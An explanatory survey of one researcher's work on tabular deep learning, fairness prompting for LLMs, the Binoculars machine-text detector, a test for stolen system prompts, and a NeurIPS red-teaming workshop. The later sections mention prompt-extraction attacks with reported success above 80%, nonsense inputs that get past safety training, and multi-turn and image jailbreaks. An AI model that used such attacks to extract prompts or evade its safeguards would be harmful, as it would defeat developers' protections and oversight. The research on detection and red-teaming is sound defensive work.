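On tabular data, neural networks compete with gradient-boosted decision trees, many small trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. In *Transfer Learning with Deep Tabular Models* (2022), presented at ICLR in 2023, Levin, Cherepanova and colleagues asked whether neural networks have an advantage when data is scarce, because they can reuse what they learned on a related task. The researchers trained networks on records of 34,925 intensive-care patients to predict 11 diagnoses, then adapted them to a twelfth using between 4 and 200 patients. The networks ranked above the trees at every sample size, even when the trees received predictions of the other 11 diagnoses as extra columns. This was a favourable case for transfer, since all the data came from one hospital and had the same columns. For tables whose columns differ, the researchers proposed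 predicting the missing column and then training on the predicted values, which often worked about as well as using the real ones.

Cherepanova was first of eight authors on *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning* (Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues, 2023), a NeurIPS paper comparing methods for choosing which columns of a dataset to keep. The researchers added three kinds of extra columns to 12 real datasets: random noise, noisy copies of existing columns, and products of existing columns. They then measured how well a network performed with the columns each method chose. Their own method, Deep Lasso, trains a network with a penalty on how strongly its loss responds to small changes in each column, so that it learns to ignore unhelpful columns. Deep Lasso had little or no advantage against pure noise, where tree-based selection did as well or better.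 When three-quarters of the columns were noisy copies, its average rank with a simple network was 1.42 (1 is best), versus 2.58 for the tree method XGBoost. With products, the ranks were 2.17 and 5.00.

The next two papers used transformers, the type of network behind LLMs. One such network, TabPFN, is trained in advance on artificial tables. It then reads a new table's labelled rows and predicts the missing labels without further training, but it can handle only about 1,000 rows. In *TuneTables*, Feuer, Schirrmeister and colleagues (2024) got around this limit by compressing a large table into a small set of learned artificial rows. Cherepanova was third of eight authors on this paper, which also appeared at NeurIPS. TuneTables had the best average rank of all the methods tested on 98 datasets, but its lead over the next two was not statistically significant, and it took over seven times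 as long to run as the leading tree methods. Feuer and colleagues also showed that users can tune the artificial rows for fairness as well as accuracy. In 2025, Jayawardhana and colleagues combined trees and transformers, using the transformers to improve the trees' predictions.

### Language models and group fairness

An LLM can also make predictions from table rows written out as text. This is most useful when there is little training data, because the model has already learned, for example, that managers tend to earn more than cleaners. It may also have learned biases. In the December 2024 paper from Amazon, Cherepanova and colleagues tested four ways to make such predictions fairer between men and women without retraining the model.

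- **Prompt optimisation:** the LLM writes a one-sentence fairness instruction, sees how earlier instructions scored, and tries again, for 100 rounds.
- **Soft prompts:** training adjusts 50 tokens of the prompt as lists of numbers, with a penalty on the difference between the two sexes' chances of a positive answer.
- **Chosen examples:** the prompt includes similar people of the same sex, labelled with the LLM's own earlier predictions, and the researchers vary the share of positive examples for each sex.
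- **Self-refinement:** the LLM makes predictions for 40 people at a time, compares the rates for men and women, and changes borderline answers if they differ by more than 15 percentage points.

Of the four datasets, Adult (1994) and ACS Income (New York, 2018) are about whether Americans earn more than $50,000 a year. ACS Coverage, also from New York, is about public health insurance, and German Credit is about who will repay a loan. The main measure is the demographic parity ratio, for which 1 is perfect. The researchers chose it partly because calculating it requires only the model's decisions, not the correct answers. The table gives accuracy / parity ratio for two of the five models.

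| Model and method | Adult | German Credit | ACS Coverage | ACS Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, unchanged | 83% / 0.36 | 62% / 0.82 | 67% / 0.49 | 76% / 0.86 |
| Optimised prompt | 81% / 0.55 | 70% / 0.90 | 66% / 0.94 | 71% / 0.92 |
| Chosen examples | 80% / 0.93 | 57% / 0.95 | 66% / 0.93 | 76% / 0.99 |
| Soft prompt | 75% / 0.90 | 65% / 0.97 | 56% / 0.92 | 75% / 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet, unchanged | 79% / 0.50 | 66% / 0.93 | 63% / 0.77 | 76% / 0.82 |
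| Self-refinement | 73% / 0.98 | 63% / 0.97 | 64% / 0.72 | 75% / 0.90 |

The effect on accuracy varies widely. Chosen examples did not lower Mistral's accuracy on ACS Income but lowered it by five points on German Credit, where an optimised prompt raised it by eight. Soft prompts lowered Mistral's accuracy by 11 points on ACS Coverage. Self-refinement lowered Claude's accuracy by six points on Adult and made its predictions on ACS Coverage less fair. Self-refinement can also give two similar people different answers, because it changes individual decisions to even out the totals. Cherepanova and colleagues recommend chosen examples and optimised prompts for general use.

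Better parity sometimes came with worse equalized odds. When chosen examples raised Mistral's parity ratio on ACS Income from 0.86 to 0.99, its equalized odds ratio fell from 0.89 to 0.59. Mistral then made favourable predictions for men and women at nearly equal rates, but its error rates differed much more between them.

The way the researchers picked the winning prompts and examples is also a problem. They checked accuracy on 50 labelled cases but measured parity on the test set itself, then reported versions that did well on both. That is defensible when, for example, a bank wants to even out decisions for a fixed list of applicants, since it can measure parity without knowing who will repay. But it probably makes the ratios look better than they would be for new applicants, and the 2021 experiments had shown how poorly fairness can carry over to new people.

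## Language model security and red teaming, 2023 to 2026

Cherepanova's first paper on language models came out in January 2024, four months after the move to Amazon. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild et al., 2024) presented a detector of machine-written text that needs no examples of such text for training. Cherepanova was the third of eight authors, and the paper still gave Maryland as Cherepanova's affiliation. It appeared at ICML later that year.

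### How Binoculars works

An LLM reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how much the text surprises the model. Binoculars uses its logarithm,

log PPL = −(1/L) Σᵢ log qᵢ(xᵢ)

where L is the number of tokens, xᵢ is the token at position i, and qᵢ(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave it after reading everything before it. Machine-written text usually has lower perplexity than human text, because LLMs tend to choose tokens that other LLMs also consider likely.

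Perplexity alone is a poor detector, because the detector sees the answer without the request. If someone asks a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, the answer will contain odd combinations of words, and a detector may mistake the oddness for a human author. Hans and colleagues call this the capybara problem. Their solution is to estimate how surprising the text would be if a second LLM had chosen each token. This is the cross-perplexity:

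log X-PPL = −(1/L) Σᵢ Σᵥ pᵢ(v) · log qᵢ(v)

Here v runs over every token in the vocabulary, and pᵢ(v) is the second model's probability for it at position i. The Binoculars score is the ratio

B = log PPL / log X-PPL

A score below 0.901 counts as machine-written. The two models are Falcon-7B-Instruct (q) and Falcon-7B (p), which are closely related and free to download.

Suppose a text reads "She poured the tea into a" and only three words can follow. The first model gives "cup" a probability of 0.5, "mug" 0.4 and "hat" 0.1, and the second gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the first model's surprise is 0.69 for "cup", 0.92 for "mug" and 2.30 for "hat". The cross-perplexity term weights these by the second model's probabilities, so it is 0.6 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.92. Dividing the next word's surprise by this term gives 0.75 for "cup", which suggests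 a machine wrote it, and 2.5 for "hat", which suggests a person did. On a real text, Binoculars averages both quantities over all the tokens before dividing.

GPT-4's answer about the capybara had a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text. But its cross-perplexity was also high, so its score was only 0.73 and Binoculars correctly classified it as machine text.

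### Results in 2024

Binoculars detected over 90% of the news, creative writing and student essays written by ChatGPT at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000. Hans and colleagues set such a strict rate because they considered wrongly accusing a human writer the most worrying error. On a separate collection of answers to varied instructions, Binoculars detected 92% of GPT-3's answers and 89.6% of GPT-4's. Asking another model, Llama 2, to write like a pirate lowered detection by only about 1%.

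Earlier research found that commercial detectors wrongly flagged 48% to 76% of English essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of such essays in a similar collection, with or without grammar corrections.

Binoculars does badly on famous texts, which LLMs have partly memorised and can therefore predict easily. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and three of the 11 famous texts in the test were classified as machine-written. The detector also missed much machine-written text in languages such as Urdu and Bulgarian. Hans and colleagues did not test source code or deliberate attempts to avoid detection.

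### Tests on newer models

Later tests have partly confirmed the low false-positive rate. In *Echoes of Automation* (2025), Binoculars was 99.96% accurate on about 17,000 *Washington Post* articles from 2012 to 2017, before GPT models were public, which implies about seven false alarms. *Gen-Review* (2025) reports that Binoculars caught every review in a set of LLM-written peer reviews, but also flagged some reviews that people had submitted to a real conference. Nobody knows whether those reviewers had used an LLM, and the paper warns against false accusations.

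Binoculars did much worse in Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They had 23 LLM versions, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite about 4,000 scientific abstracts that people had written before ChatGPT. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human abstracts, a hundred times the rate Hans and colleagues allowed, Binoculars caught a median of 2.5% of the rewrites. The table compares Binoculars with a detector that Nakajima and Mizuno trained on rewrites by earlier models from the same company.

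| Model that rewrote the abstracts | Caught by Binoculars | Caught by the trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.3% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3 | 14.9% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.8% | 85.5% |
| Muse-Glimmer | 0.5% | 3.8% |

The newer models partly explain the low detection rates. Binoculars caught 9.4% of the rewrites by OpenAI's November 2024 version of GPT-4o but at most 2% for any OpenAI model from GPT-5 onward. However, it caught only 0.1% of the rewrites by GPT-4, even though it had detected nearly nine in ten of that model's answers in the 2024 paper, so the task must also matter a great deal. A rewritten abstract keeps much of its author's content and technical vocabulary, which may lead Binoculars to classify it as human-written. The rewrites still contain detectable traces, since a detector trained on the same model's rewrites typically caught 99.9%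 of them.

Researchers still use Binoculars to measure how common machine-written text is. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) evaluated five detectors and kept two, including Binoculars, for a study of 5.1 million web pages. They used Binoculars only for English because it caught just 15.1% of machine-written text in a test on other languages. They combined the detectors' results in a statistical model that corrects for false positives and false negatives, and estimated that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text by August 2026. Detectors like Binoculars are better suited to such estimates than to judging one student or author, because a single verdict cannot be corrected in a comparable way.

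### Testing for a copied system prompt

Developers put a lot of work into system prompts, and a good one can distinguish a chatbot product from its rivals. System prompts are also easy to steal. In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) cite success rates above 80% for attacks that get commercial systems to reveal their prompts. A thief can then reuse the prompt in another product, and its owner sees only that product's answers.

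*Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (February 2025) proposes a statistical test for this situation, called Prompt Detective. Cherepanova was second of five authors, after Roman Levin, and the other three had all worked on Binoculars. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, describe the test as follows:

1. The owner puts the same set of questions to the suspect chatbot and to one running the owner's prompt, and collects several answers to each question from both.
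2. A sentence-embedding model turns every answer into a vector that represents its meaning.
3. The owner averages the vectors for each chatbot and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two averages. The closer it is to 1, the more alike the answers are.
4. For each question, the owner pools the answers from both chatbots, splits them at random into two equal groups, and recalculates the cosine. The owner repeats this many times.
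5. The p-value is the share of these random splits whose cosine is as low as the real one or lower. If it is below a chosen threshold, such as 0.05, the test concludes that the prompts differ.

Suppose the real cosine is 0.92. If only four of 1,000 random splits give a value that low, the p-value is 0.004, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If 540 do, the p-value is 0.54, and the test gives no evidence of a difference.

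This makes the test better at clearing a suspect than at proving theft. A low p-value is good evidence that the suspect is not running an exact copy of the prompt on the same model. A high p-value means only that the owner found no difference, which can happen even when the prompts differ if there are too few answers or the questions don't reveal the difference. A stolen prompt running on a different model would probably produce a low p-value too.

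If the two chatbots are identical, a test with a threshold of 0.05 wrongly finds a difference about 5% of the time. The threshold alone does not determine how often the test misses real differences, which also depends on the prompts and the number of answers.

Kröger and Barkett measured both errors when using the test for a different purpose, to detect whether a company had changed its chatbot's system prompt to promote a religious or political outlook. Across four models, the test wrongly reported a change in 5 of 196 unchanged pairs and missed 10 of 454 changed ones. These rates are not from the original paper, and they may understate the errors in cases of theft, because some of the changes tested were much bigger than a thief would need to make. One altered prompt, for example, told the model that it was a Christian who believes in the truth of the Bible.

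The test may also be too sensitive to detect stolen prompts reliably. Kröger and Barkett note that, in the original experiments, even typos in a system prompt could produce a detectable difference. Someone who reworded a stolen prompt might therefore go undetected.

Chen and colleagues' later method avoids this problem by checking whether the suspect's answers are closer to the original's than an unrelated prompt's answers are. Its AUC, for which 0.5 is chance, was 0.876 when both chatbots used the same model and 0.725 when they used different ones. It worked well on paraphrased prompts, but on one task with short answers, adding a one-sentence instruction to use a formal tone reduced the AUC from 0.978 to 0.547.

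### The workshop on red teaming

In *Talking Nonsense* (2024), Cherepanova and Zou found that LLMs can respond coherently to text that looks meaningless to people, and suggested that safety training does not extend to such inputs. Both then helped organise *Red Teaming GenAI: What Can We Learn from Adversaries?*, a full-day event on finding failures of this general kind, at NeurIPS on 15 December 2024.

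NeurIPS lists eight organisers for the workshop: Cherepanova, Bo Li, Niv Cohen, Yifei Wang, Yisen Wang, Avital Shafran, Nil-Jana Akpinar and James Zou. They wrote its description jointly, so it is not a statement of Cherepanova's own views. Their central question was how to identify the risks of new systems before those systems cause harm in use. They argued that fixed benchmarks go out of date as developers tailor models to them, and that evaluations have to keep up with the latest attacks because safety researchers keep finding new ways to make models fail. They also wanted quantitative evaluation alongside red teaming, and said that many risks remained despite work on alignment and jailbreak defences.

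The programme had seven invited talks, a panel, six short talks on contributed papers and nearly 40 posters. Danqi Chen spoke about simple failures in generative models and how to fix them, Niloofar Mireshghallah spoke about leaks of private information and copying that is not word for word, and Max Kaufmann spoke about red teaming in government. Jonas Geiping, one of Cherepanova's regular co-authors, asked when adversarial attacks on language models matter at all.

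Several of the contributed papers concern how far a successful attack or defence carries over to other conditions. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Nathaniel Li and colleagues reported that defences do not yet hold up when a person spreads an attack over several messages. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues reported failures to find images that would jailbreak one model and then work on others. Valentyn Boreiko, Geiping and others examined what a realistic attacker would look like.

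### Critics of red teaming

Many critics doubt that red teaming is defined well enough for companies and governments to rely on it as much as they do. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the research literature and six exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. It found no agreement on what red teaming covers, who should do it or how to judge its success. A 2023 US executive order mentioned red teaming eight times but did not settle such questions.

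In the case studies by Feffer and colleagues, crowdsourced teams with limited time sought harmful outputs that were easy to produce, so more complex risks could go untested. Organisers of only half the exercises published specific examples of the harmful behaviour they had found. Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", a show of safety that mainly reassures regulators.

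Others object that red teaming is too narrow. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that many exercises test the model alone and neglect flaws that appear only when it is part of a larger product. For instance, a model that behaves well in a chat window may still do damage when it can read someone's email and send replies. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) adds that unrepresentative teams may design the wrong tests or leave some out.

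Supporters have responded partly by changing how red teaming is done. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) accepts that red teaming is "not a silver bullet". It describes a public exercise meant to address two of the complaints: that in-house teams miss harms users would notice, and that standard lists of harms are too general for a particular setting. Feffer and colleagues themselves list questions for organisers to answer, such as what threat they are testing for, who is on the team and who will see the results.

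*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) proposes treating red teaming as measurement. Testers would first define the threat in terms of probabilities and state exactly what quantity they want to estimate. Otherwise, their results can be misleading. For example, if an attack works 1% of the time, a team that tries it once per harmful request will report a success rate of about 1%. A team that makes 100 independent attempts at each request, and counts the request as a success if any attempt works, will report about 63% for the same model.

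The critics are right that a red team's failure to find a flaw is weak evidence of safety, especially if nobody knows how hard the team looked. But the workshop's organisers mainly defended red teaming as a way to discover flaws, and it can do that without covering everything, because one reproducible failure is enough to show that a defence is flawed. Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, so the dispute is mostly about whether it can also prove safety to regulators and the public.

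### Public statements

Cherepanova's most direct comment on the state of the field is on the homepage, where Cherepanova writes that language models bring "great capabilities" but that researchers keep finding new vulnerabilities and ways for them to fail, and that "we still do not understand their inner workings". The remark introduces a description of Cherepanova's research and concerns the models of 2023 or early 2024.

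A limited search found no interview or recorded talk by Cherepanova, and no public statement on long-term AI risk or on regulation.
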